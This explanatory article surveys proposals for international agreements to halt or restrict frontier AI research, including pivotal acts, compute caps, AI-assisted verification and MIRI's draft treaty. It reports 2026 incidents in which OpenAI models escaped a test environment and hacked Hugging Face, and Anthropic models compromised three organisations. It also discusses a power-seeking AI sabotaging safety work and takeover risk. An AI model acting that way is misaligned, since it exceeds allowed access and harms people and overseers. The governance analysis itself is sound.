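# International agreements to halt certain AI research, and how they differ from halting AI progress now

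## What a pivotal process is, and what a ban on AI research would stop

An international ban on AI research would be an agreement among states to forbid some of the work that makes AI systems more capable and to let one another check that this work has stopped. Most proposals aim to prevent or delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that surpasses humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build such systems, and many researchers doubt that anyone could control them. No such ban is in force. It is unclear whether states could agree to one, and whether they would do so before AI systems can help with the task or only afterwards.

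Much of the vocabulary of this debate comes from people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) described an "acute risk period" during which some actor could build an uncontrolled AI that causes a global catastrophe. MIRI argued that humanity needs time and stable conditions to work out what a good long-run future would be. It concluded that the acute risk period has to end first, because people who make irreversible decisions under time pressure are likely to get them badly wrong. The entry *acute risk period* in the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong uses the phrase more broadly to include nuclear war, but the debate about research bans concerns the risk from AI.

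At the time, MIRI expected one project to end the period. That project would build a minimal form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs at human level across all cognitive domains, and use it to develop a technology that removed the danger.

### The pivotal act

A pivotal act is a single large action by one actor that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (June 2022) that because AI chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading, five other developers will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one can. A careful developer who builds only a weak, harmless system changes nothing, because a less careful one catches up some months later. On this view, the careful developer has to use a powerful system, while few others have one, to stop the rest from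 finishing theirs.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", meaning destroy the processors on which developers train AI. He said he does not advocate this. He uses the example to show roughly how much power a pivotal act would need, and he called it a mild overestimate. He also denied that any "weak" pivotal act exists, arguing that an AI able to stop every other AI project in the world is too powerful for its limits alone to make it safe.

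In its older, stricter sense, a pivotal act must make a large positive difference a billion years later. The post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* criticizes the use of the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. One commenter replied that a delay can count if somebody has a plan for turning the extra years into a lasting good outcome. That condition applies to treaties too, since a ten-year moratorium that changes nothing else only postpones the danger. Another commenter would drop the concept altogether. He argued that nuclear power plants get most of their safety from the many layers of defence engineers add, not from one heroic intervention.

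Two months before Yudkowsky's essay, the AI researcher Andrew Critch criticized the idea on different grounds in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He was responding to an argument he had heard from dozens of people. He accepted its two premises: AGI could cause human extinction, and if other projects carry on after the first safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But he rejected the conclusion that the first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware. He argued that well before it has AGI, a company will have surprising capabilities to show to neutral and influential outsiders, who can then help to bring in regulation, so the company does not have to do everything itself at the last minute.

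Critch's larger complaint was that the intention does harm long before anyone acts on it. Staff change jobs and talk, so rival developers learn that a competitor is prepared to wreck their equipment. They fear for their property and even their physical safety, and race harder with less caution. The laboratory also has to recruit people willing to violate other people's property and national borders. Such a team will find it hard to cooperate with outside institutions, will come to distrust its own members as it grows, and will feel pressure to use any powerful technology quickly before somebody stops it. Critch thought humanity should have the means to shut down hardware in an emergency, but that AI developers should not be the ones planning to build them.

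Several readers replied that supporters of pivotal acts commit no fallacy and are only more pessimistic about persuading governments. One wrote that saying the job belongs to the United Nations does little good for someone who cannot get the United Nations to care. The disagreement depends largely on how likely governments are to be persuaded, so arguments about laboratory culture will not settle it.

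### Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes

*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, June 2022) defines a pivotal outcome as a change large enough to turn humanity from a dangerous path onto a safer one. A pivotal process brings about such a change through many states and institutions, each doing a part. Critch's example of an outcome is an "AI immune system", which combines a far more secure internet with a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to physically shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Imposing this system on the world through a single institution would be a pivotal act. The same outcome would come from a pivotal process if some companies designed the emitters, several states installed them in their own territories and others secured the networks. Critch argued that the process would be safer and more feasible, but left open whether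 humanity would manage it.

A pivotal process may still involve force when many groups share the work. Yudkowsky replied under the post by asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they had in mind for countries that refused. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and that vague plans sound less frightening than they should.

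A treaty against dangerous AI research is a candidate for a pivotal process. Legislatures would pass the prohibitions, national agencies would enforce them at home, and inspectors would compare their findings. The treaty would count as a pivotal process only if the combined effect ended the acute risk period. The distinction between a pivotal process and a pivotal act is also less sharp than the definitions suggest, because a ban that one power forced on all the others through sabotage or threats would have the legal form of a treaty and most of the features that Critch disliked in a pivotal act.

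### The three inputs to AI progress

The effect of a ban on AI research depends on what makes AI better. People usually attribute AI progress to three inputs: computation (often called "compute"), data and algorithms. Computation is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that chips perform to train a model. Data is what the model learns from. Algorithms are the methods used, including the design of the network and the procedure that adjusts it during training.

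Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods that let developers reach the same capability with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures it in two ways: how much less computation a developer needs this year to match last year's model, and how much more capable a model a developer can get this year from the same amount of computation as last year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of the first quantity that range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction per year.

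A simple model shows what this does to a cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the conventional formula as

C = A × T

where C is an index of capability, T is training computation and A is the quality of the algorithms. Suppose that a treaty fixes T at 10^24 FLOP. If A triples every year, then after four years a run at the cap gives 81 times the original value of C, as much as a run of about 8 × 10^25 FLOP would have given with the old methods. At the sixtyfold estimate, a single year does most of that. To hold capability still even at the lower rate, states would have to cut the cap to a third of its size every year.

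Barnett describes two resulting problems. Developers on monitored machines can eventually train a dangerous model without exceeding the threshold, so the threshold has to come down. The computation needed for a dangerous model also falls towards what a small, unmonitored cluster can supply. If one consumer graphics card eventually sufficed, governing AI through its chips would probably become infeasible. Barnett works at MIRI, which favours a halt, but researchers elsewhere accept the basic point. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a treaty that caps training computation and remarks that even a cap below the level in common use would not pause AI development, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

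However, some of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas may have been the effect of larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how far past improvements depended on scale. They extrapolated that two changes could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a rebalancing of model size against training data. Both bring larger gains in larger training runs, and computing budgets for notable models were growing about 4.1-fold a year.

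If that is right, a cap on computation would also slow the gains from algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the extreme case with a model in which better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T. With T frozen, capability rises until it reaches T² and then stops. But the paper also offers another explanation of the evidence, which is that researchers may have developed methods that suit large scales because they expected larger scales. Under a cap, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that work at small scales, and we cannot tell from past data how much they would find.

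A limit on training leaves two more gaps. Developers can get better results from an existing model by running it for longer on each problem, which Barnett calls inference scaling, and a training cap does not restrict this. A cap on single runs also does not limit how many chips the world makes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which the stock of computation continues to grow. In this model, the longer the pause has lasted, the sooner a country that advances in secret reaches the frozen frontier, and the less time other countries have to respond.

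### National rules, a general halt, and bans on particular research

People use words such as "ban", "pause" and "regulation" for measures that differ in whom they bind and in how much they stop.

A national regulation binds only developers within one state. Whether it is mild, such as legal liability or a duty to report on safety, or a complete domestic stop, foreign developers can carry on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Gan gives a reason to think that the leader would stay ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. A follower progresses partly by learning from what the leader has already done, and it has less of that work left to learn from as the gap closes.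 The lead would still be temporary, and Barnett concludes that sustained restraint of almost any kind implies international verification, meaning methods that give each state justified confidence that the others are keeping the rules.

A halt is a binding stop to the advance of frontier AI capabilities that leaves existing systems in use. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep serving their current models but would have to stop developing stronger ones. Inspectors have a far better chance of finding training than use, because a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on a single cluster of a few chips.

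Some proposals described as pauses would not achieve a halt in this sense. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a global policy regime that would prevent training runs above a critical threshold of computation. Progress below the threshold would continue at whatever rate algorithms and data allowed, and that rate is the quantity in dispute above. For this reason, the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues limits research as well as the scale of training.

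The remaining kind of agreement forbids named lines of research and leaves other AI work alone. Restricted research is the general term for AI research that an agreement limits, whether it is banned outright or controlled, meaning that researchers may continue under monitoring. (*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) uses "restricted" only for the banned part.) Candidates include work on general-purpose capabilities, distributed training and, possibly, the design of better AI chips. Distributed training threatens the verification system because it spreads one training run over many separate clusters, each perhaps too small to attract an inspector. A treaty might also single out recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same.

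A research ban alone would leave the opposite gap from a cap on computation, because developers could still apply known methods with more chips and more data. Scher therefore holds that neither measure would stop progress without the other. But a narrow ban may have a more modest purpose, such as blocking one especially dangerous line of research while the rest of the field continues. Barnett counts slowing and steering development as forms of restraint alongside halting it, and notes that the infrastructure for monitoring chips would be largely the same for all three.

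An effective halt therefore includes restrictions on some research, so people often confuse a halt with a research ban. But a government can support a ban on a particular method and still oppose a halt.

States could conclude either kind of treaty now, with the inspectors and intelligence services they have, or later, when AI systems may be able to read code and research records for the inspectors. Critch's definition of a pivotal process fits a treaty made at either time, but the timing would change what the treaty has to cover. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement enters into force. A ban would then have to cover software that anyone can copy, as well as the people who now do the research.

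## The case for an agreement reached with the help of AI

Some researchers expect states to agree on limits to AI research much more easily once AI systems can help them. Inspection is expensive and intrusive today, experts dispute how large the danger is, and diplomats work far more slowly than AI developers. AI systems well short of superintelligence might ease all these difficulties. Many states and institutions could then forbid the most dangerous lines of research and check on one another, and the acute risk period would end without any single project imposing its will on the world. Proponents of parts of this view disagree about how much AI should help and how early an agreement has to start.

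### Critch's argument for many actors

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch agreed with Yudkowsky that an AI powerful enough to stop every other project is dangerous to use. He concluded that people should not try to get the whole change from a single laboratory or machine.

He called a distributed process safer because it can change the world piece by piece. A laboratory that tried to build his "AI immune system" alone would give every rival and army a reason to interfere. If states instead decided one at a time whether to install the pulse devices, a state could see how they performed in a neighbouring country before buying any.

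Critch also called the process easier, although he conceded that getting a result through many actors is usually harder than through one. He thought this case was an exception because a lone actor creates opposition to itself, through the fear and recruiting problems he had described in his earlier essay.

Yudkowsky's questions about monitoring and violence apply no matter how many actors share the work. He also asked whether the plan included AI drones to kill political leaders who opposed it, and how anyone could be sure that the resulting "world dictatorship" would stay friendly to its citizens. Critch's post partly answers the charge of vagueness, but it doesn't answer these questions. Critch had admitted that the immune system needed many more details and asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that it would be pivotal, because his subject was how such an outcome comes about.

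Other commenters asked whether the immune system could work at all. One, who has spent a career on hardware and software systems, believed that non-nuclear pulse devices still rely on chemical warheads. If so, a United States system that shut down a rogue AI in China or Russia would in effect be firing a missile into another country. The same commenter was more hopeful about protecting the detectors from hackers, and sketched a design in which monitoring computers send encrypted alerts to an isolated supervisor and people review each alert before the system acts. But even a detector that no one has hacked can miss a rogue AI or raise a false alarm. Another commenter pointed out that operators who never update the detector must have solved a very hard problem permanently on the first attempt, but if they do update it, a rogue AI can attack the people who write the updates. Anyone searching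 for forbidden AI, including inspectors under a research ban, faces these problems, though a mistaken report does less harm than a mistaken strike.

Another commenter wanted the debate to centre on outcomes. If one actor destroys everyone else's hardware, this commenter argued, it is clear why the world is then safe from AGI. The commenter knew of no process that would lead to a comparably safe state, and thought the general advantages of distributed action were irrelevant without a concrete example. Elsewhere in the discussion, someone suggested that a process might aim to ensure either that nobody builds autonomous AGI or that somebody builds it only after researchers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A sceptic answered that states would then have to finish the process before any laboratory could carry out a pivotal act with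 AGI, and thought a crash programme on the technical problem was much more likely to succeed. A ban on the research that leads to autonomous AGI is a concrete example of such a process, but proposing a ban does not show that states can achieve one.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, argued that pivotal acts should be discussed openly. He welcomed discussion of processes too, and objected only to treating acts as villainous. He preferred milder acts to destroying hardware. For example, an AGI project could emulate human brains in software and run thousands of fast copies of the best thinkers. The copies would monitor AI projects worldwide and step in before something dangerous happened. He suspected that some local step resembling a pivotal act would be necessary in any case. He also worried that flaws are harder to see in complex plans with many actors, and that committees would slow down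 promising projects until they failed.

Bensinger distinguished between making a project less likely to cause harm itself and making harm less likely overall. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk that a test would harm someone, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Likewise, an AGI project that waits for many institutions to approve each step may cause no disaster itself and still lose to a careless rival. He therefore favoured slowing the whole field now but opposed extra hurdles for a careful project that is already building AGI. This objection is strong against an agreement that binds only willing developers but much weaker against a treaty that also binds careless ones.

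One commenter replied that the concept of a pivotal act narrows people's thinking too, because it leaves out small shifts that might add up, such as getting a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. The two disagreed about how abruptly AI would become powerful and how likely catastrophe was by default. Each gave the other's preferred route about a 2–5% chance of being the solution.

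### A survey of DeepMind's alignment team

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) collects the views of eight members of the alignment team at the AI company DeepMind on the 43 arguments in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. They answered anonymously and spoke for themselves. They rated how much they agreed or disagreed with each argument, and some added comments.

Respondents disagreed most with four claims, one of which was that a pivotal act is necessary. They accepted that somebody has to end the acute risk period, but rejected the assumption that a small number of actors would do so through one discrete, unilateral action. One expected that an understandable strategy on a human timescale would probably be enough. Another listed better uses for an AGI than a pivotal act, such as getting people to adopt stronger restrictions, explaining the risks of misalignment, devising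 better regulation and speeding up alignment work. This respondent also doubted that the future depends on a tiny group responsible for saving the world, and thought it closer to the truth that a tiny group wants to build a very ambitious and dangerous AGI, while most people would support building many systems that are more limited but could still produce great wealth.

The team was divided over Yudkowsky's claim that the world cannot simply decide not to build AGI. One respondent thought worldwide cooperation would be very difficult, but that cooperation among Western laboratories was feasible and might be enough to end the risk period or buy time. Another thought an agreement was unlikely but noted that extreme things can happen in global politics in extreme enough circumstances.

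The respondents were also divided over narrow AI (systems with limited abilities). One agreed with Yudkowsky that a weak system would not end the risk period. Another thought that narrow AI could help humans cooperate. In a comment on a related argument, a respondent went further, suggesting that people could end the risk period by cooperating, perhaps with help from narrow AI, without any AI system having dangerous capabilities. This is close to the whole case for an AI-assisted agreement, but the respondent did not explain how narrow AI would help.

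The organisers listed the questions on which the disagreements depend. One was whether global cooperation is so difficult that an AGI would have to deploy powerful new technology to achieve it. If so, the AI that produces this technology is probably already dangerous, and an agreement loses much of its advantage over a pivotal act. If persuasion, regulation and monitoring are enough, weaker systems can help. In a later comment, one organiser felt somewhat more optimistic about cooperation after a year of progress in AI governance.

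The survey shows that some researchers at a leading company took this route seriously in 2022, but not how common the view was. Eight members of one team answered, and some rated the original arguments while others rated short summaries. Respondents often agreed with an argument as stated but doubted that it implied much about the risk, and the organisers concluded that they should have asked for a separate score for each judgement. They also sorted each row of the results by level of agreement, so readers cannot tell whether the people who rejected pivotal acts were those who had hopes for cooperation.

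### What AI could add to an agreement

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a much fuller account of how AI could help. He wants developers to use AI systems to help make the next systems safe. This work includes alignment research, better estimates of risk, and what he calls capability restraint, the ability to slow or steer AI development when safety requires it. His suggestions are relevant to each stage of an agreement.

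Governments have to believe in the danger before they will agree to a halt. AI systems could design and run tests of other AI systems, and could help researchers deliberately build models that exhibit a suspected kind of misbehaviour, so that officials can examine it. AI systems could also make forecasts, which people could compare with what later happened to learn how far to trust the systems before a treaty depends on them.

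States need terms that each prefers to having no agreement. Carlsmith suggests that AI systems could act as negotiators, find deals that benefit all sides, and design mechanisms that make promises more credible. They could also help with drafting. A treaty on AI research would need definitions that keep up with new methods, and an AI system could search each draft for loopholes.

The next stage is inspection. In AI-assisted verification, AI systems read code, research records or computer workloads and report only what bears on compliance. A human inspector who read the same material would learn a rival's commercial and military secrets, and an inspection agency would struggle to hire enough experts to read it all. Carlsmith includes private and trustworthy inspection among the technologies that AI might help develop, along with on-chip mechanisms that monitor how people use the chips. AI-assisted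 verification requires that the parties can trust the AI inspector, which is a separate problem.

If the agreement allows some further development, somebody has to approve it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in his own name, explains in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) why this is harder between states than within one. A company can show a domestic regulator its safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe to build, and rely on the regulator to keep its secrets. An international body would employ people from rival states, so if the United States submitted a safety case, it would expect its algorithms to reach China, and any covert project there, almost at once. Carlsmith mentions AI-assisted evaluation as a possible way around this but does not explain how it would work.

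Finally, the parties need a way to respond to violations. AI could help governments improve export controls and develop cyberattacks that shut down forbidden projects. In the extreme case, AI systems would serve in the armies that enforce the agreement, a use Carlsmith calls one of the scariest on his list.

Yudkowsky's objection applies here too. Carlsmith thinks that being highly confident that no illicit algorithmic research is happening anywhere would require surveillance that is frightening in itself, even if AI protected people's privacy. AI that lowers the cost of inspection also lowers the cost of mass surveillance.

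Carlsmith also expects AI labour to help less with restraint than with technical research, because restraint depends on the interests and decisions of people and institutions. An AI negotiator may find a deal that would leave both sides better off, but governments would still need the political will to sign it.

### When the help would arrive

Carlsmith uses "sweet spot" for the stage when AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions around them. He argues that if states can sustain restraint for only a limited time, they gain more by pausing at this stage than earlier, because AI systems can work on safety throughout the pause. AI might also need less capability to help with coordination than with alignment research, so it could become useful for treaties first.

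He also gives reasons against waiting. States' capacity for restraint may not be fixed, because an early effort would give them practice, institutions and political support that make later efforts easier. And he thinks people are right to be sceptical of anyone who races towards the danger and promises to brake at the last moment.

There may be no sweet spot in which AI systems can transform diplomacy but can't yet take over. Even if there is one, developers may pass through it too quickly for states to use it. A power-seeking AI system might also sabotage work on safety or treaties while doing good work on AI capabilities. As Carlsmith understands their view, MIRI's leaders think people will have to enhance human intelligence before anyone can solve alignment, which would probably require a long global pause.

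The DeepMind survey raised the related question of whether AI systems will become useful for cooperation before or after they become capable of advanced deception. In the later comment, the organiser reported that deception seemed to lag a little behind usefulness so far. He or she was describing models much weaker than today's, so the comment is weak evidence about current systems.

Forethought, a research organisation, has published a rough proposal for when to hold the negotiations. The United States would promise to pause frontier AI development for one month at the start of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI speeds up technological development as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A panel of experts would decide when this point had come, guided by technical benchmarks and economic indicators. During the month, a convention would draft treaties on AI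 development and other matters, such as new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital minds. Countries that verifiably paused could send delegates, but the United States would probably make the final decisions.

The panel would have to choose a moment late enough that delegates have good AI assistance and political leaders can see what is about to happen. It should also come before AI takeover is a serious risk, and before one country is so far ahead that it can ignore threats from the others. The proposal keeps the pause short so that a country with a lead of several months could accept it, and the delegates could extend it if they needed more time.

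Forethought regards immediate regulation as the most compelling alternative, but argues that early regulators would lack AI assistance, know less about what is coming and have fewer supporters. It also expects that a planned convention would encourage governments to do much of the regulatory work beforehand.

The proposal is less convincing about what happens after the convention. If the United States soon becomes far more powerful than everyone else, it could ignore the treaties. Forethought answers that it might choose to keep them anyway, or that the delegates could agree to develop AI further only through an international collaboration. The first relies on goodwill, and the second would require the United States to give up the lead that the short pause was meant to preserve. A commenter also warned that if no intelligence explosion comes, governments may neglect the dangers of gradual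 progress while they wait for one.

### Controlled takeoff

In other proposals, states make the agreement by ordinary means and AI systems strengthen it later. Supporters of these proposals want a controlled takeoff, in which AI systems improve slowly and under rules as they become far more capable than people. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) ranks strategies by how much political will they need. Plan A requires strong international cooperation and allows about ten years for safety work and a slow takeoff. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months, and in Plan D, a small team inside a company works on the risk with limited computation and almost no institutional support.

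The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) sets out a detailed scenario, also called Plan A. The group, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays it to 2040. Semafor reported the plan in July 2026 as a call for a temporary pause of frontier research. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe it as roughly a decade of slower, transparent development, which is closer to a controlled takeoff than a halt.

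80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) lists the principles behind the plan. Data centres that train frontier models would publish what they do, including their training methods and alignment techniques, while those that serve customers would stay private. Several companies in several countries would reach similar levels of capability, so no project could build an overwhelming lead. Progress would also be reversible, because the parties would destroy the computing capacity added since signing if the deal broke down. Each side might hold kill switches for the other's new machines, or the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where an attack on them would be less likely to start a world war.

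The plan also partly answers Yudkowsky's question about who would be in charge. According to the same interview, each country would regulate its own companies and everyone could verify what the others were doing, with no single global regulator. The project estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that states could declare, and that verification hardware would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new one. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the deal has to benefit each side even if the other cheats whenever it can. The parties therefore start with physical steps that don't require advanced AI, taking joint control of the supply of new chips and establishing where all the existing ones are.

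Plan A also treats research differently from a ban. *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) identifies openness as the core of the plan, because the parties would decide what to regulate by looking at one another's AI research. They would have few secrets left to protect, so they would have less need for a discreet AI inspector. But covert projects could also learn from the published methods. Carlsmith expects national security officials to find such sharing very hard to accept, especially in the leading country, which would lose its algorithmic advantage.

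*Plan A by AI 2040* (2026), a review of the scenario, predicts that AI systems will be weak enforcers when the deal has to start but will improve significantly afterwards. The review draws on the argument that a rising state cannot guarantee it will keep its promises once it is stronger, so a declining rival distrusts them and may prefer to fight while it still can. AI systems could enforce those promises, and the reviewer expects the deal to become more stable once lie detection works well on humans.

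States may have little time to wait for AI tools that can help them negotiate. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. If he is about right, governments that want to use such tools to negotiate the first agreement have roughly two years to get them, settle the terms and set up inspections.

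## The case for halting frontier AI now

An AI system capable enough to rescue a negotiation or do most of the work on alignment may also be capable enough to cause the catastrophe the negotiators fear. Supporters of an immediate halt think nobody can tell in advance which models will be useful without being dangerous. Developers get more helpful systems by training stronger models, so states that wait for this help also let developers build systems that could be dangerous.

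### Stopping before the danger begins

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, would prefer to limit AI systems based on what they can do. They propose limiting the computation used in training instead, because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model either, so they conclude that states should set the limit below the level at which they expect danger.

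Stopping too late is also a worse mistake than stopping too early. States that stop too early lose some benefits for a time but can relax the rules later, while those that stop too late may lose control permanently. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks. Scher and colleagues call even a 10% risk of extinction unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. The survey answers are guesses about something that has never happened, and they don't show that the danger is close. But the case for halting now depends only on the risk being substantial and on nobody being able to locate the threshold for losing control.

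Two incidents in 2026 support the claim about prediction. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had compromised three organisations, having been given internet access through a misunderstanding with a testing partner. In both cases, the developer did not know what its models would do until after they had done it. The incidents do not show that these models were close to superintelligence.

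An early halt is also easier to verify, because inspectors can detect training more easily than use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that once someone has trained a dangerous system, governance would have to focus on inference (running finished models), and measures aimed at training would matter less. The same problem arises with a model that can automate AI research, because its users could use it to develop algorithms that make up for missing chips. Scher and colleagues expect controls on inference to be more invasive and perhaps eventually impossible.

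In August 2025, they thought it was not obvious that existing models could advance superintelligence much in this way. *AI breakout time*, a LessWrong post, describes a world in which existing models already speed up the development of their successors significantly, and infers that the last fifth of the way to dangerous capabilities will take less time than the fifth before it. If a pause began at a higher level of capability, a country that broke it would therefore reach dangerous capabilities sooner, and other countries would have less time to respond. This assumes that the help from AI outweighs any tendency for improvements to become harder to find, which is still an open question.

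Governments may also lose track of the hardware while they wait. Barnett notes that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, so new chips are much easier to track than chips already sold. He speculates that chips could be made without giant factories. He considers the loss of this oversight difficult to reverse, and the release of autonomous AI models almost impossible to reverse. Scher and colleagues add that large secret state data centres probably do not exist yet, but governments may build them once they recognise what superintelligence would mean for their power.

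Carlsmith hopes for a pause at a stage when AI can do safety research but cannot take over. Scher and colleagues object that the first human-level systems may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, while stronger ones carry more risk of takeover. Developers would also have to align the early systems, or get useful work out of unaligned ones, and be justifiably confident that they had succeeded. Scher and colleagues concede that the plan might work if developers were far more cautious than they are today, but call it an irresponsible gamble.

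If frontier AI development were halted now, people could still use existing models for alignment research and diplomacy. They would lose the extra help that stronger models could give, but nobody has shown that this help is necessary or that it would arrive before the danger does.

### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a full draft treaty with a commentary on most of its articles. They want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Conditions for ending the halt could include years of success in alignment research, agreement among experts that the methods work, and a single, globally monitored project to continue development.

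The treaty would start with the United States and China. A pact between the two alone would hold only until the next closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years, so they would use their influence to bring in nearly every other country. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A technical body would run the system day to day, and either country could veto its decisions. In urgent cases, the head of that body could immediately change the thresholds or the boundaries of restricted research, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

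The draft treaty defines ASI as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A ban based only on this definition would come too late, because a court could apply it only to a system that already existed. The treaty therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build ASI. The main limits are on training runs and clusters of chips. It measures a cluster by how many H100s, a common Nvidia data-centre chip, would give the same computing power.

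| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report with all code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors; approved techniques only |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Cluster equal to 16 H100s or fewer | May stay outside monitored facilities |
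| Cluster equal to more than 16 H100s | Only in a declared facility under monitoring |

The ban's threshold is below the compute used to train models that were already near the frontier in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models above 10^24. They set the threshold low because better algorithms could produce more capable models with the same compute. Since many of the existing models are free to download, the treaty limits how much more they can be trained but does not restrict their use.

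The threshold of 16 H100s fits the limits on training. A cluster that size cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own one. At half its top speed, it would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A small undeclared cluster could therefore reach the monitored range fairly easily, but would take years to reach the banned one.

Each country would have 120 days to find all its larger clusters and place them in declared facilities. Big data centres could stay where they are under their current owners, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to installation, and the council could limit how many the world produces each year. By default, members would not sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty, which would give those countries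 a reason to join.

Finding existing chips is the least certain part of this plan. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about centres with 1,000, and expect the task to become quite difficult below 100. The treaty's threshold of 16 is well below that.

The draft treaty's articles on research cover work that advances towards ASI and work that would make the treaty harder to verify. Defining such work and checking for it are separate problems, but the draft's rules on training help with the checking. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, so if inspectors find an unfamiliar method in the code, they have evidence that somebody has done forbidden research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to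 contribute to this research.

Much AI work would continue under the treaty. Companies could run existing chatbots, and hobbyists could train small models. The technical body could also exempt work on self-driving cars, medical technology or safety testing, even above the 10^24 limit if it supervised the run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would still mean giving up valuable AI capabilities and the American lead, impose costs on industry, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse, although they think the present race carries more of that risk.

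One proposed treaty to halt frontier AI would be introduced in stages, because its drafters saw no political will for it in 2025. States would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, and take more demanding steps as support grows. They could also phase in the rules on chips, declaring data centres above 100,000 H100s in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty. A slower schedule would be easier for inspectors, but it would also give governments more time to hide chips. The early stages would not halt anything, so under this plan a halt "now" means immediately starting the steps that lead to a halt.

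### How fast a cap on computation wears out

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but include them because a cap on computation becomes less effective as algorithms improve. How soon that happens depends on how far the cap is from the largest training runs and how fast algorithms improve.

William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that he thinks OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship model, for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. If each chip did the work of one H100 at 40% of its rated speed, five months of training would use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 500 times the cap of 10^24.

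Suppose that better methods divide the computation needed for a given capability by r every year. The number of years until a run at the cap can match today's frontier is then

t = log(500) / log(r)

Scher and colleagues take r = 3 from historical trends, which gives about 5.7 years. A sixfold rate, still near the bottom of the range Barnett cites, gives about 3.5 years, and the sixtyfold rate at the top gives 1.5 years. An error in the estimate of the frontier matters less. If OpenAI used three times as much computation as assumed, the cap would last one more year at the threefold rate.

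After 5.7 years of threefold progress, somebody with 16 undeclared H100s could also train a model as capable as Astra in two years.

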